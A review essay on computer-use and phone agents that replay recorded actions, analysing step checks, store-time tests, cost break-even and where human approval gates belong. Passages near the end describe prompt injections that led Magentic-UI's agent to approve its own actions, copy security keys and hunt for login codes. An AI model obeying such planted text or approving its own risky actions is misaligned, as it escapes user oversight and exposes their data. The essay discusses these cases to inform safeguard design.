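In *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject*, an October 2026 paper on phone agents, Bai, Zhang and Feng describe a controller that decides at each step whether to reuse the recorded action unchanged, rewrite it with a new value, or reject it and let the agent act. After the agent has acted, the controller checks the new screen and may return to the recording, so one bad step doesn't make the rest of the recording unusable.

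They write each recorded step as

$$e = (v_i, a, v_j, z), \qquad z = (g, k, s, r, \phi^-, \phi^+)$$

Action *a* leads from screen state *v<sub>i</sub>* to *v<sub>j</sub>*. For each step, *g* is the purpose, *k* the slots, *s* how to find the target, and *r* the risk. The controller needs evidence φ⁻ before acting and φ⁺ afterwards.

In the main example, a recording orders one jasmine milk tea, but the user now wants two. The steps that lead to the drink still apply, so the controller reuses them. It changes the quantity from 1 to 2 and checks that the screen shows 2. If it can't find the quantity control, it rejects the step and the agent takes over. The click that adds the drink to the cart stays the same, but the check after it must now confirm that the cart contains two jasmine milk teas. A controller that kept the old check would treat a correct cart as an error. Placing the order takes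 further steps, so even a correct cart doesn't show that the order has gone through.

The new value has to come from the current request. The controller can't turn "my usual drink" into jasmine milk tea just because the user ordered it last week. It also performs each recorded action only once per run, even if the check afterwards fails, which should help prevent double orders.

Bai and colleagues sort the changes that can upset a recording into six kinds.

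| What has changed | Example | What the controller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Background state | Dark mode is already on | Leave the switch alone, since tapping it would turn dark mode off |
| Layout or workflow | A button has moved, or the app has a new selection page | Find the button again, or reject the old path |
| Interrupting window | A pop-up covers the page | Close it only after verifying that it is harmless; stop for permission, login and payment windows |
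| Value in the request | Two milk teas instead of one | Rewrite the value and check the result |
| Person, product or place | A different contact or hotel | Find the new one in the current interface |
| Wording of the request | "Enable Wi-Fi" instead of "Turn on Wi-Fi" | Reuse the same procedure, but reject a vague reference it can't resolve |

A screen can match the recording and still call for a different action. The dark-mode page may open normally with the switch in its usual place, but the right action depends on whether the switch is already on. The controller therefore checks whether the goal is already met before it acts. This check can also go wrong. If the user asks for one more phone in a shopping cart that already contains one, finding a phone in the cart doesn't show that the request has been completed. The controller should instead check whether the quantity has gone up by one.

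Bai and colleagues tested three of the six kinds of change (background state, values and wording) on four phone models, using 100 to 110 tasks. Replay alone succeeded on 44% to 60% of tasks, depending on the agent and the kind of change. The full system succeeded on 92% to 98%, as judged by a person beside the phone. But only the full system could call on the agent when replay failed, so its higher success rate reflects both better checks and a second chance at the task. It doesn't show how often the three decisions were right. Bai and colleagues point out that overall success can hide wrongly reused actions that the agent later repairs, but they give no error rate for reuse.

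### How much the step checks add

Li provides the most direct evidence, having removed PreAct's step checks and run the same actions as a plain script. Both versions attempted 15 Android tasks with the same three random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run.

| Seed | Tasks completed with step checks | Tasks completed without |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 11 |
| 100 | 12 | 12 |
| 1337 | 11 | 10 |

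With the checks on, PreAct completed an average of 0.67 more tasks per seed than the plain script, or two more out of 45 in total. Li gives *p* = 0.125 and calls the result suggestive. That is the probability of winning on all three seeds by chance, so it counts the tie as a win. A sign test normally leaves out ties, and two wins out of two give *p* = 0.25. In a separate experiment with the same tasks and seeds, PreAct with its checks on averaged 10.67 tasks instead of 11.67. The settings may not have been identical, but this difference between two runs of the checked version is larger than the difference between the checked version and the plain script.

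So the experiment can't establish that step checks raise the success rate or that they are useless. A check only matters when the screen departs from the recording, and benchmark tasks are short and start from a clean, scripted state. If an unexpected window appeared at 1% of steps, a ten-step replay would have about a 10% chance of encountering one, and 45 such replays would include only four or five of these windows. Over the 318 actions of an average OSWorld 2.0 workflow, the chance of encountering at least one would be 96%.

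Success rates also measure only part of what the checks are for. A replay that stops at an unexpected screen and one that keeps clicking and deletes a file both count as one failed task. Li argues that the value of the checks is mainly in how a run fails. That is plausible, but testing it would require counting harmful actions, which this experiment didn't do. Another possible explanation for the small effect is that many of PreAct's checks are too weak to detect a problem.

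### When the screen changes after the check

Even a reliable check only confirms what was on the screen when it ran, and the screen can change before the click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and click for an ordinary agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

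Ordinary web pages change in less time than that. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the Forbes homepage loading an advertisement over the spot where an agent was about to click. In other cases nothing visibly moves, as when a price refreshes above an unchanged "Confirm" button or a login session expires while the page looks the same. The danger is that the same action can have a different effect, so that a click intended to buy a ticket at £40 buys it at £60.

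One remedy is for the software to record changes to the page while the model is deciding, then check that record just before acting. If something relevant has changed, the software cancels the action. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but the page can still change between the final check and the click.

When PreAct replays a step, it acts as soon as the step check passes, without calling a model in between, so it should avoid most of the delay that Xu measured. The delay returns whenever a model is called. If EchoPath calls a model to find a missing button, the answer is based on a screenshot that may be several seconds old, so it would be sensible to check again before clicking. A second screenshot wouldn't catch everything, because Xu found that a purely visual check misses changes that leave no visible trace.

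### Checks that pass on the wrong evidence

A fast check doesn't help if it tests the wrong thing. For example, PreAct's weak check on the first name passes if the "Last name" field is visible. That field is still visible when the typing fails silently, so replay moves on and eventually presses Save.

Li recorded five programs that ran to the end in this way without completing the task. Besides the missing contact, one created a folder that wasn't in the expected place, one left Chrome's history in the wrong state, one put a wrong formula in a spreadsheet and one gave a chart the wrong properties. PreAct would normally have rejected these programs before reuse, but the store-time check was switched off for these runs. They show that a program can pass all its step checks without completing its task. Over five repeated runs, the formula program failed every time, while the Chrome history program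 failed only twice.

Better checks confirm that an action had its intended effect, rather than that the next action is possible. Bai and colleagues give the example of a recording that sets a timer for ten minutes, when the user now wants fifteen. Before typing, the controller confirms that the timer editor is open, that no window is in the way, and that it has found the duration field. Afterwards, the field must show fifteen minutes, and a change of screen isn't enough. Starting the timer is a separate step, after which the controller must confirm that the timer is running.

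Exact values need careful checking. EchoPath prompts a model to compare screenshots from before and after an action, and not to accept a text entry just because the requested characters appear somewhere in it. For example, a field containing "555-01422" is wrong even though it includes Maria's whole number. EchoPath also instructs the model to look for leftover text and signs of unsaved changes.

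For the contact task, the strongest evidence would come from reopening Maria's saved entry and reading back her name and number. That would add only a few steps to PreAct's program. But on AndroidWorld, Bai and colleagues found that preparing for actions and reading the interface afterwards could take up 40% of a run. They read the interface less often in their phone tests, which made replay faster but gave it fewer chances to detect a change.

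## Which recordings are kept and what repeated runs gain

Li's faulty contact program, which presses Save without creating a contact, is worse than a single failed run because every replay repeats the mistake. An agent working from scratch might make the mistake once and avoid it the next day. PreAct also creates a new program only after a replay stops early, so a faulty program that always reaches its last step can stay in the library indefinitely.

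### Testing a recording before keeping it

PreAct uses a store-time check to keep such programs out. After the agent completes a task and a model turns the run into a program, PreAct resets the phone or computer to the task's starting state and runs the program. The benchmark's scoring script then checks whether the task is complete. PreAct stores the program only if the replay reaches its final state without an error and passes the script's check.

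The script detects the program that doesn't save a contact. PreAct also requires a clean replay because a badly formed action can fail to do anything without raising an error, even though the environment still holds a correct result from an earlier step.

The check can miss errors because it repeats the original task with the original values, adding Emilia Gonzalez again with the same phone number. If the converting model had left Emilia's number in the program instead of making it a slot, the program would pass the check and then give Maria Lopez the wrong number. A second test with invented details would catch this fault but would require another replay. Li acknowledges that a stored program can still fail when its slots receive new values.

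PreAct tests each program only once, so a pass can also be luck. The program for clearing Chrome's history succeeded in only three of its five runs because the browser's session and history differed from one reset to the next. A program with a 60% chance of passing one test has a 22% chance of passing three in a row.

Replay makes an agent's actions repeatable, but whether the outcome is right depends on the recording and on the state of the software. The Chrome program took the same actions every time and still got different results, while the spreadsheet program gave the same wrong result every time. Neither Li nor the developers of EchoPath report how often replay succeeds in every one of several runs, which is how Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured reliability.

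### Second runs with and without the check

To find out what the check contributes, Li had PreAct do each set of tasks twice. The first run began with an empty library, and the second could use any programs saved from the first. Li did both runs with the check on and again with it off.

| Tasks | Repetitions in each condition | Completed with the check, first run → second run | Change | Completed without the check, first run → second run | Change |
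|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Android tasks | 5 | 9.8 → 11.0 | +1.2 | 11.0 → 9.6 | −1.4 |
| 6 desktop tasks | 5 | 5.0 → 5.2 | +0.2 | 5.2 → 2.8 | −2.4 |
| 12 web tasks | 4 | 6.0 → 2.0 | −4.0 | 5.75 → 0 | −5.75 |

Li subtracts the change from first to second run without the check from the change with it, and estimates that the check adds 2.6 tasks on Android, 2.6 on the desktop and 1.75 on the web. The Android figure is probably too high. The check should hardly affect the first run, but the first runs without it happened to score 1.2 tasks higher, which left more room for a drop. Comparing only the second runs gives a difference of 1.4 tasks on Android, 2.4 on the desktop and 2.0 on the web. The evidence that the check helps still looks strong on Android and the desktop, where the second run with the check scored higher in all ten pairs.

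The desktop result depends on very few programs. Without the check, PreAct lost 12 successes across the five repetitions, and the faulty formula, chart and Chrome programs account for 11 of them. This is good evidence that a few bad recordings can cause many failures, but weak evidence about how common bad recordings are.

PreAct's score on Android should rise on a second run even if replay is no better at the tasks than the agent, because successes are kept and failures are retried. Tasks that succeeded the first time had a tested program to repeat, while those that failed had left no program, so the agent tried them again. In an experiment with three seeds, PreAct used replay for at least part of 50% to 73% of the tasks that got through setup on the second run, and the agent handled the others.

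### Web tasks and the missing fallback

The web tasks ask questions about an online shop, such as which product sold best in 2022. The check rejected about 83% of the programs made for them. All the web programs in Li's audit read information from a screenshot. Li attributes the rejections to pages that had changed since the recording, and elsewhere in the paper to step checks that were too closely tied to details of the page. Both may have contributed. When Li switched off the store-time check, all 48 replays on the second run scored zero.

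When Gemini wrote the programs instead of Claude, the rejection rate rose to about 89%. Gemini's programs usually failed at the first step, whereas Claude's tended to run to the end and return a wrong answer.

Even with the check on, the web score fell by four tasks, partly because of a design fault. When the check had rejected a task's program, the second run had nothing to replay, and this version of PreAct didn't call the agent instead. Li then added a fallback that runs the agent from scratch in these cases, and compared the result with two other recording tools, Muscle-Mem and Workflow-Use.

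| System | Web tasks completed, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct, without the added fallback | 6.0 of 12 | 2.0 of 12 |
| PreAct, with the added fallback | 7.25 | 6.25 |
| Muscle-Mem | 7.0 | 6.25 |
| Workflow-Use | 7.0 | 0 |

Li concludes that PreAct with the fallback and Muscle-Mem are statistically indistinguishable, but with four repetitions each, the comparison could miss a real difference of nearly three tasks in either direction. The tie is also weak evidence about replay, because Muscle-Mem had no usable recording for 50% to 67% of the tasks and simply ran the agent again. PreAct's second run used about 65,000 tokens, more than the roughly 50,000 used by a first run. Both systems did reasonably well mainly because they let the agent start over.

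A library helps even less with new tasks. Li's test on 30 new desktop tasks suggested that stored programs can lower the score, and Li concludes that the benefit comes from repeating known tasks.

### Tasks that shouldn't run twice

The store-time check performs the whole task a second time. This is harmless in a benchmark, because a reset wipes out the first attempt. On a real account, the check would make a recorded payment again, resend a recorded email or, for the contact program, add Emilia to the address book a second time.

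Li lists this as a limitation and suggests three substitutes but doesn't test them. Software could inspect the end result without changing it, run the program in a sandbox, or undo the second run.

Looking up Emilia in the contact list is safe and easy, but straight after the first run it only confirms that the agent added her, not that the program made from that run would do the same. Testing the program this way would have to wait until its first real use, so its first user would be the tester. A sandbox does test the program, provided that the copy behaves like the real application. A company may have such a copy of its own software but rarely of a supplier's website. Undoing the run works for a duplicate contact but not for an email that someone has already read.

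Outside a benchmark, there is also no scoring script. EchoPath includes a prompt that could replace it by having a model judge from a screenshot whether the goal is visibly complete. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the model judges wrongly.

EchoPath relies on the result of the original run instead of repeating the task. If that run passed its evaluation, a model picks out the steps worth keeping, gives a reason for each step it drops, and recommends whether to store the recording. It removes about 30% of the steps, mostly exploratory clicks, corrections and needless waits. But the evaluation applies to the full run, and Zhao and colleagues don't describe testing the shortened version before it becomes active. A click that looks pointless may have closed a pop-up that would otherwise block the next button. The prompt includes a warning about such steps, but if the model drops one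 by mistake, the error won't show up until the recording is reused.

In *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a person or another agent inspects the recorded steps and screenshots before they are reused. Inspection also avoids a second payment, but a reviewer can miss a fault that appears only when the recording runs.

### Repeating tasks that an agent has already solved

Zhao and colleagues report the largest test of a second run. They reran 159 OSWorld-Verified tasks for which EchoPath had an active recording, using a lower screen resolution so that the original coordinates would no longer work. They compared EchoPath with Synapse, which shows the model an earlier trajectory as an example and lets it plan the task again.

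| Run | Success | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | All, by selection | About 572,000 | About 270 seconds |
| EchoPath with GPT-5.5 | 91.2% | 20,370 | 127.5 seconds |
| EchoPath with Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 30,503 | 139.3 seconds |
| EchoPath with Kimi K3 | 87.3% | 19,928 | 130.5 seconds |
| Synapse with GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 586,386 | 315.7 seconds |

With GPT-5.5, EchoPath used about 96% fewer tokens than the original runs and took roughly half the time. The paper's claim of a 60% time saving fits the comparison with Synapse, which was slower than the original runs. Token use with GPT-5.5 varied widely around the median, from 674, which is close to pure replay, to 245,736, which suggests the model had to do a large part of some tasks.

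With GPT-5.5, EchoPath failed on 14 of the 159 tasks and Synapse on 13, although each task had succeeded before. (The percentages for Claude and Kimi don't match any whole number of tasks out of 159, so those runs presumably covered slightly different sets.) The comparison lacks an ordinary agent that repeats the same tasks without any memory. Three-run figures from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues roughly imply that a GPT-5 agent that has solved a task once would solve it again 79% to 89% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent 87% to 94% of the time. The tasks and models differ, but EchoPath's 91% success rate is about what one might expect from running a good agent again, so on this evidence its clear advantage is lower cost.

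Bai and colleagues tested their controller on AndroidWorld with five agents built on small models of 4 to 9 billion parameters.

| Agent's model | Success, agent alone | Success, with replay | Fewer tokens | Speed compared with the agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 59.1% | 57.7% | 89.6% | 1.7× |
| MAI-UI-8B | 66.4% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 1.9× |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 71.7% | 67.8% | 78.0% | 1.5× |
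| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 51.0% | 48.9% | 89.0% | 1.4× |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 21.0% | 19.7% | 79.2% | 1.2× |

Replay appears to cut tokens by about 80% in exchange for a small loss of success, between 1.3 and 3.9 percentage points. The loss follows largely from how the authors define success. GUI-Owl completed 59.1% of tasks alone, and only those successes could supply recordings. When it had such a recording, the full system succeeded 97.7% of the time. Bai and colleagues multiply the two:

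$$0.591 \times 0.977 \approx 0.577$$

The second number can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the agent's own score. The product also counts every task that the agent failed the first time as a failure the second time, although a real user could let the agent try again. Li's scores include those second attempts. This difference alone could explain why Li reports a gain on Android while Bai and colleagues report a loss.

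The success rate on tasks with a recording is more useful. It ranged from 94.0% to 97.7% across the five agents and measures nearly the same thing as EchoPath's 91%, though on different tasks.

There is also reason for some caution about the savings. Bai and colleagues measure them only where the agent alone and the full system both succeeded, so a replay that went wrong and wasted ten minutes doesn't count. Their speed figure is the average of the individual tasks' speedups, which gives large gains extra weight. If one task drops from 100 seconds to 20 and another stays at 100, the average speedup is 3×, but the two tasks together are only 1.67 times as fast. The figures also don't include the work of making the recordings.

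Avoiding three-quarters of the model calls might seem enough to make an agent four times as fast. It isn't, because the agent still has to read the interface, perform the actions and wait for pages. If model calls take up a fraction *m* of an ordinary run and replay avoids a fraction *d* of them, the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{1-md}$$

Preparation and reading the interface could take 40% of an AndroidWorld run, so *m* is at most 0.6 in such a run. With *m* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.75, the speedup is about 1.8×, near the top of the range in the table. On real phones, where the controller read the interface less often, the speedup was 1.8× to 3.9×.

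*SkillDroid* (2026) tests a phone agent over 150 rounds of 15 types of task, which is closer to everyday repetition than a single second run. The agent succeeded in 85.3% of rounds, 23 percentage points more than an agent without memory, and made 49% fewer model calls. In 79 rounds it replayed a stored skill, and all 79 succeeded, at 2.4 times the speed. With only 79 replays, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. The overall score implies that the agent succeeded in only about 69% of the other rounds. The replayed tasks may have been easier, since an agent can only store a skill for a task it has already completed.

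In all these studies, the developers tested their own system. Bai and colleagues wanted to compare theirs with SkillDroid and EchoPath but couldn't find a public implementation of either, although the EchoPath paper links to a code repository.

### When a recording pays for itself

A recording costs extra time once and saves time on each later run. Suppose an ordinary agent run takes one unit of time, the store-time check adds *c* units, and replay is *s* times as fast as the agent. After *n* runs, an agent that records nothing has spent *n* units, while one that records the first run and replays it afterwards has spent

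$$1 + c + \frac{n-1}{s}$$

Recording comes out ahead when

$$n > 1 + \frac{c}{1-1/s}$$

Li reports median times of 47 seconds for the agent and 76 seconds for the check on Android, so the check added about 162%. On the desktop, the agent took 65 seconds and the check took 141, adding 217%. Li also reports that replay is 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent, or roughly ten times.

| Runs so far | Agent only | With a recording, check adds 162% | With a recording, check adds 217% |
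|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.62 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.82 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.92 | 3.47 |

The Android recording has made up the time spent on it by the third run, and the desktop recording by the fourth. These results hold for any speed between 8.5 and 13. Even an instantaneous replay couldn't recover the time on the second run, because the check takes longer than an entire agent run. Li's claim that the time "is repaid the first time the task recurs" therefore can't be right on these numbers.

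The calculation mixes platforms, because Li timed the check on Android and the desktop but measured the speed of replay on the web. For Android, Li says only that a replayed task finishes "in seconds". The web is also where the check rejected most programs, and Li doesn't say how many of the timed replays gave the right answer. If an Android replay really takes about five seconds, most of the 76-second check must be spent on something else, presumably resetting and scoring, so with a quicker reset, recording would start saving time overall sooner.

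Slower replay makes a large difference to how many runs it takes to recover the extra time. With the same 162% overhead, a replay twice as fast as the agent, roughly EchoPath's result, would recover the time on the fifth run. A replay 1.5 times as fast would recover it on the sixth run, and one 1.2 times as fast on the eleventh. These figures are only illustrations, since neither EchoPath nor Bai and colleagues' controller uses PreAct's check.

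Failed replays delay break-even further. If 30% of replays end with the agent doing the whole task again, the Android recording needs four runs to break even instead of three, and the desktop recording needs five instead of four. Rejected programs delay it even more. At the web's rejection rate of 83%, PreAct would need about six attempts on average to add one program to the library. If each attempt took 162% extra time, recovering that time would take around 17 runs. Break-even in tokens probably comes sooner, because replaying a program during the check needs no per-step model calls.

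Whether to record at all depends on how often the task will come up again, which the software usually can't predict. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) draws on a classic problem about renting or buying. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent until the rent paid equals the price of the skis, then buy. This never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. With Li's Android figures, a similar rule would record the task on the second run instead of the first, which avoids running a check on tasks that never recur. The paper's system, PACE, decides when to record within a token budget and counts the tokens used in failed attempts as well as successful ones.

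### Updating and retiring recordings

A recording also has to work for long enough to make up for the time spent creating it. If someone files an expense claim every month on a website that changes its layout every quarter, each recording would work for three runs. Based on the Android figures, it would save less than a fifth of the time of one agent run before it broke, and based on the desktop figures, it would lose time.

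Software engineers have long had this problem with recorded tests of websites. According to *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), such tests mostly break because the page's selectors or structure have changed, not because the site has dropped the function. An agent can therefore usually still do the task and make a new recording. A company can often keep a desktop program at a fixed version, as *SKILL.nb* (2026) points out, but it can't stop someone else's website from changing.

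Some recordings break within a single run. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes stored skills that refer to page elements by temporary ID numbers. After the first click the page may reload and assign new numbers, so the next action may find no element or click the wrong one. Asking a model to find each element again would solve the problem but lose most of what replay saves.

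*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) gives a rare figure for how often recorded procedures need repair. About 5% of its small programs, which fetch answers from live websites, needed fixing during the evaluation because a site had changed. A repair agent got all of them running again, but repair began only when a program raised an error, returned nothing or gave an obviously invalid answer. A program that started reading the price from the wrong row would have gone unnoticed. The programs only read pages, so a mistake couldn't submit a form or delete a file.

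The replay systems have different rules for replacing old recordings. When PreAct makes a new program for a task that already has one, it replaces the old program if the new one passes the store-time check. EchoPath borrows from version control, which programmers use to track changes to code. If a recording fails because the software has changed, EchoPath can quarantine it or create a repaired branch, and it keeps the history of retired recordings. SkillDroid rebuilds a skill when the skill becomes less reliable.

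Repair can make a recording worse if the software misjudges why it failed. *DRIVE* (2026), which describes a web agent that revises its stored skills, warns that blaming the wrong skill may lead to changes in the wrong part of the library. For example, if a brief network fault stops a page from loading, rewriting a working click would damage the recording. Waiting for several failures reduces that risk but leaves a broken recording in use for longer. *SKILL.nb* sets its thresholds by testing possible rules on past workflows and choosing those that need little maintenance while keeping failures within a set limit. It also leaves some steps as written instructions for a model when the site changes too often for repeated repairs to be worthwhile.

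Rules for repairing recordings don't help when the recording is sound but doesn't fit the current situation, such as when a form already contains someone else's details. *SkillShift-Bench* therefore changes how the agent carries out a stored skill, without changing the library.

None of the main replay experiments tested a library of recordings over months of software updates. Li's second runs used the same benchmark software as the first, and Zhao and colleagues changed only the screen resolution. Bai and colleagues list long-term adaptation as a question for further study. Zhao and colleagues recommend EchoPath for workplaces that control their application versions, themes and browser settings, where recordings should last longest.

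## Which actions should wait for a person

A good recording spares the agent many decisions, but replaying it can't undo a payment or a sent email. Before actions like these, a developer can add an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person allows or refuses the proposed action. Choosing where to put the gates is difficult because the agent may spend money on the wrong thing if there are too few, and the person might as well do the task if there are too many.

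### The parts of an approval gate

Suppose an agent has found a train ticket for £40 and is about to click "Pay". A rule about payments makes the software hold the click and ask a person to approve it. The software goes ahead with the click only if the person approves.

An approval request has to contain enough detail for the person to notice a mistake. In its computer-use guide, OpenAI advises developers to explain the action, the risk, and how the agent will apply the data or change. If the agent is about to share private data, the request should also state which data, who will receive it and why. A person can spot a wrong date in "Pay £40 for the 9:15 to Leeds on Tuesday, with the card ending 4421", but not in "Continue with the purchase?"

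Approval requests for clicks are hard to write. When an agent sends an email through a direct connection to a mail program, the software can copy the recipient and text from the command into the request. But a click command contains only coordinates, such as (1180, 640), so the software has to work out what the click will do from the accessibility tree, the screenshot or the agent's explanation. If the agent has misread the page, its explanation will probably be wrong too.

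The answers a user can give also matter. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built Magentic-UI, an open-source web agent, at Microsoft Research to study human oversight. At its approval gates, the user can only approve or disapprove, so refusing to pay for a 9:15 booking doesn't tell the agent to book the 10:15 instead. Four of the 12 people in their user study wanted a third option.

A person can decide on each action as it comes up, or decide in advance for all future actions of that kind. In the Claude.ai and Claude Desktop apps, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might always let Claude read the calendar but require approval before it sends someone an invitation.

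Finally, something has to enforce the approval gate. OpenAI's guide includes passages that developers can paste into an agent's instructions, but these rely on the model to stop and ask. A prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page for the model to mistake for instructions, could then keep it from asking. A gate in the harness works even if the model doesn't ask, but the agent must not be able to reach the approval button. When Mozannar and colleagues switched off Magentic-UI's protections, prompt injections got the agent to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions.

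### Plans, actions, classes and results

A person can approve something much broader or narrower than one click.

| What the person approves | Example | What the person can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | Find a morning train to Leeds and buy a ticket | A misunderstood goal | The agent buys a ticket for the wrong day |
| A single action | Pay £40 for the 9:15 on Tuesday | A wrong price, date or recipient | Long tasks produce many requests |
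| A class of actions | Read the calendar at any time | A kind of action that the person never wants | One action in the class does harm |
| A finished result | A drafted reply | Mistakes in the draft | Earlier steps have already had effects |

Magentic-UI writes its plan as a list of steps in plain language, and the user can edit the steps before accepting them. This is an easy way to catch misunderstandings. For example, a plan might have revealed the mistake of the agent that changed the default font for one document instead of all future documents. But the plans are coarse. On three benchmarks the median plan had only two steps, and Mozannar and colleagues often found the agent doing more within a step than the step's description covered. Accepting a plan to "buy a ticket" therefore shouldn't count as approving whatever price the agent later finds.

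Approving a class of actions saves the most effort when every action in the class has similar consequences. Calendar reads are fairly uniform in this way, but clicks are not, since one click can open a menu and another can empty an account.

Reviewing a finished result works well if the result is still private. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) describes an Anthropic agent that drafts email replies for review, and a user can discard a bad draft. If an agent has already bought a train ticket, a user who finds a mistake during review can only seek a refund.

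### What should trigger a request

The simplest rule is to ask before every action, which requires no judgement about risk but takes time. At five seconds per answer, approving the 318 tool calls in an average OSWorld 2.0 workflow would take a person 26 minutes, for a job that takes about 1.6 hours by hand. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can also turn off all the requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

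A fixed list is more selective, and users can read it in advance. A list of commands is easy to enforce because the harness can recognise an upload command without interpreting the page. A list of consequences, such as "deleting data", is closer to what people care about, but software must first work out whether a particular click will delete data. Computer-use agents usually need a model to do this.

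A model can assess how much harm an action could do and whether the user could undo it. It can also assess whether the user asked for the action, which often leads to a different decision about whether to seek approval. An agent that checks only for harm might archive an unrelated email without asking, because that is easy to undo, even though nobody requested it. One that checks only whether the user requested the action might pay £40 for the ticket they wanted without letting them check the price first, even though the payment is hard to undo.

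Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a model to check whether the user's request justifies an action. When the model blocks an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer route without interrupting the user. This reduces the number of approval requests but gives the agent more chances to get a bad action past the check. If the check wrongly passed 5% of bad actions, an agent that independently attempted five would have a 23% chance of getting at least one through.

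An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. Magentic-UI's instructions let the agent ask the user for clarification or help, but only after it has tried to manage alone. This can help an agent that knows it is stuck, but not one that is confidently wrong, such as an agent that has misread the date and sees nothing unusual about the ticket.

Mozannar and colleagues point out that there is no clear signal for when to interrupt the user. They tested requests for help on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require web browsing, files or code. A language model played the user and had a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked for help in 10% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user also commented on plans, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the gain can't be credited to well-timed requests alone. The test also didn't cover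 requests for permission to do something risky.

### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI uses a separate component called the action guard to determine when to ask the user for permission. The guard combines a fixed list with a model's judgement. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels.

| Label | Example | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user |
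| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a language model judge whether to ask |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling | Lets the agent proceed |

The labels decide the easy cases without a call to the model. Clicks, which carry most of the risk in computer use, go to the model. The guard is meant to catch potentially harmful actions as well as irreversible ones, but the labels cover only irreversibility. If a developer labelled an action "never irreversible" because the user could undo it, the guard would let it through even if it briefly exposed private data.

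Users can also give Magentic-UI a list of allowed websites. The agent has to ask before visiting any other site, and its request includes the exact address, the page title and the reason for the visit.

Evidence about the guard is limited. In the main benchmark runs, Mozannar and colleagues approved all actions automatically so that the agent could work alone. The scores from those runs measure how well the agent does tasks, not whether the guard stops the right actions.

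The user study, in which 12 participants each ran three tasks at once, is more informative. One task was to order a pizza, and six participants thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to the cart, a low-risk action that they could easily reverse. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. But two thought the number of requests was about right, and two others preferred more requests than necessary so that they wouldn't miss anything important. Because participants disagreed about which actions needed approval, even a perfectly accurate guard would annoy some of them.

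Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None succeeded against the default configuration. That result is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 12%, and even this limit assumes the attacks were a random sample of real ones, which they weren't. The default configuration also included isolated containers and a browser without the user's passwords or logged-in accounts, so an attack could fail even if the guard missed it or the user wrongly approved the action.

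With the protections off, the fake updates and similar tricks still failed against GPT-4o, but prompt injections succeeded. They could get the agent to copy private security keys and search email for one-time login codes. This is good evidence that Magentic-UI needs some protection beyond what the model itself provides, but it doesn't show how much of that protection comes from the guard. A direct test would give the guard's model a set of clicks with known consequences and count how many harmful ones it passed and how many harmless ones it stopped.

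### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's guide gives developers three levels of control. At the strictest level, the agent must hand the step over to the user to complete. This applies to the final step of a password change and to bypassing a safety barrier, such as a browser's warning about an insecure site.

At the next level, the agent asks for approval immediately before the action, even if the user mentioned it in the original request. These actions include deleting data, changing who has access to something, running newly downloaded software, sending or submitting anything on the user's behalf, confirming a financial transaction, and solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots).

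Under OpenAI's rules, explicit permission in the original request is enough for less risky actions, such as logging in to a site the user asked to visit, moving or renaming files, and uploading files. If that permission is missing or unclear, the agent should ask. Someone who says "upload my CV to this site" has already given permission, but would still have to approve the upload in Magentic-UI.

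OpenAI also recommends doing as much safe work as possible before asking. An agent that asks for permission to buy a train ticket before it has searched can't show the user the train or the price. Only the user's direct instructions count as permission. The agent should treat a sentence on a web page such as "The user has already approved this payment" as suspicious.

Anthropic's Claude Duet has similar rules and prohibits some actions outright. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the research preview opened to paying US subscribers on 21 October, through a waitlist. Duet works on its own cloud computer and can carry on after the user closes the app. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* describes an approval card that shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including every recipient. The card sits outside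 the model, so nothing the agent reads on a web page can approve or reject the action. A separate automated check, also outside the acting model, assesses whether each action matches what the user intended.

| Action | OpenAI's advice to developers | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Ask immediately before | Asks if the message may be sensitive |
| Making a payment | Ask immediately before | Asks every time |
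| Deleting information | Ask immediately before | Asks |
| Moving money between bank accounts | Ask, as for other financial transactions | Refuses, even with approval |
| Sharing health or financial details | Ask, unless the user has approved that specific use | Needs explicit consent, which the user's instruction can provide |
| Sharing a password | Ask, unless the user has approved that specific use | Refuses, even when asked |

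Duet also refuses to trade securities or access someone else's account. A flat ban protects users who would approve an action by mistake or because a scammer persuaded them, but it also blocks legitimate uses, such as moving savings to cover next month's rent.

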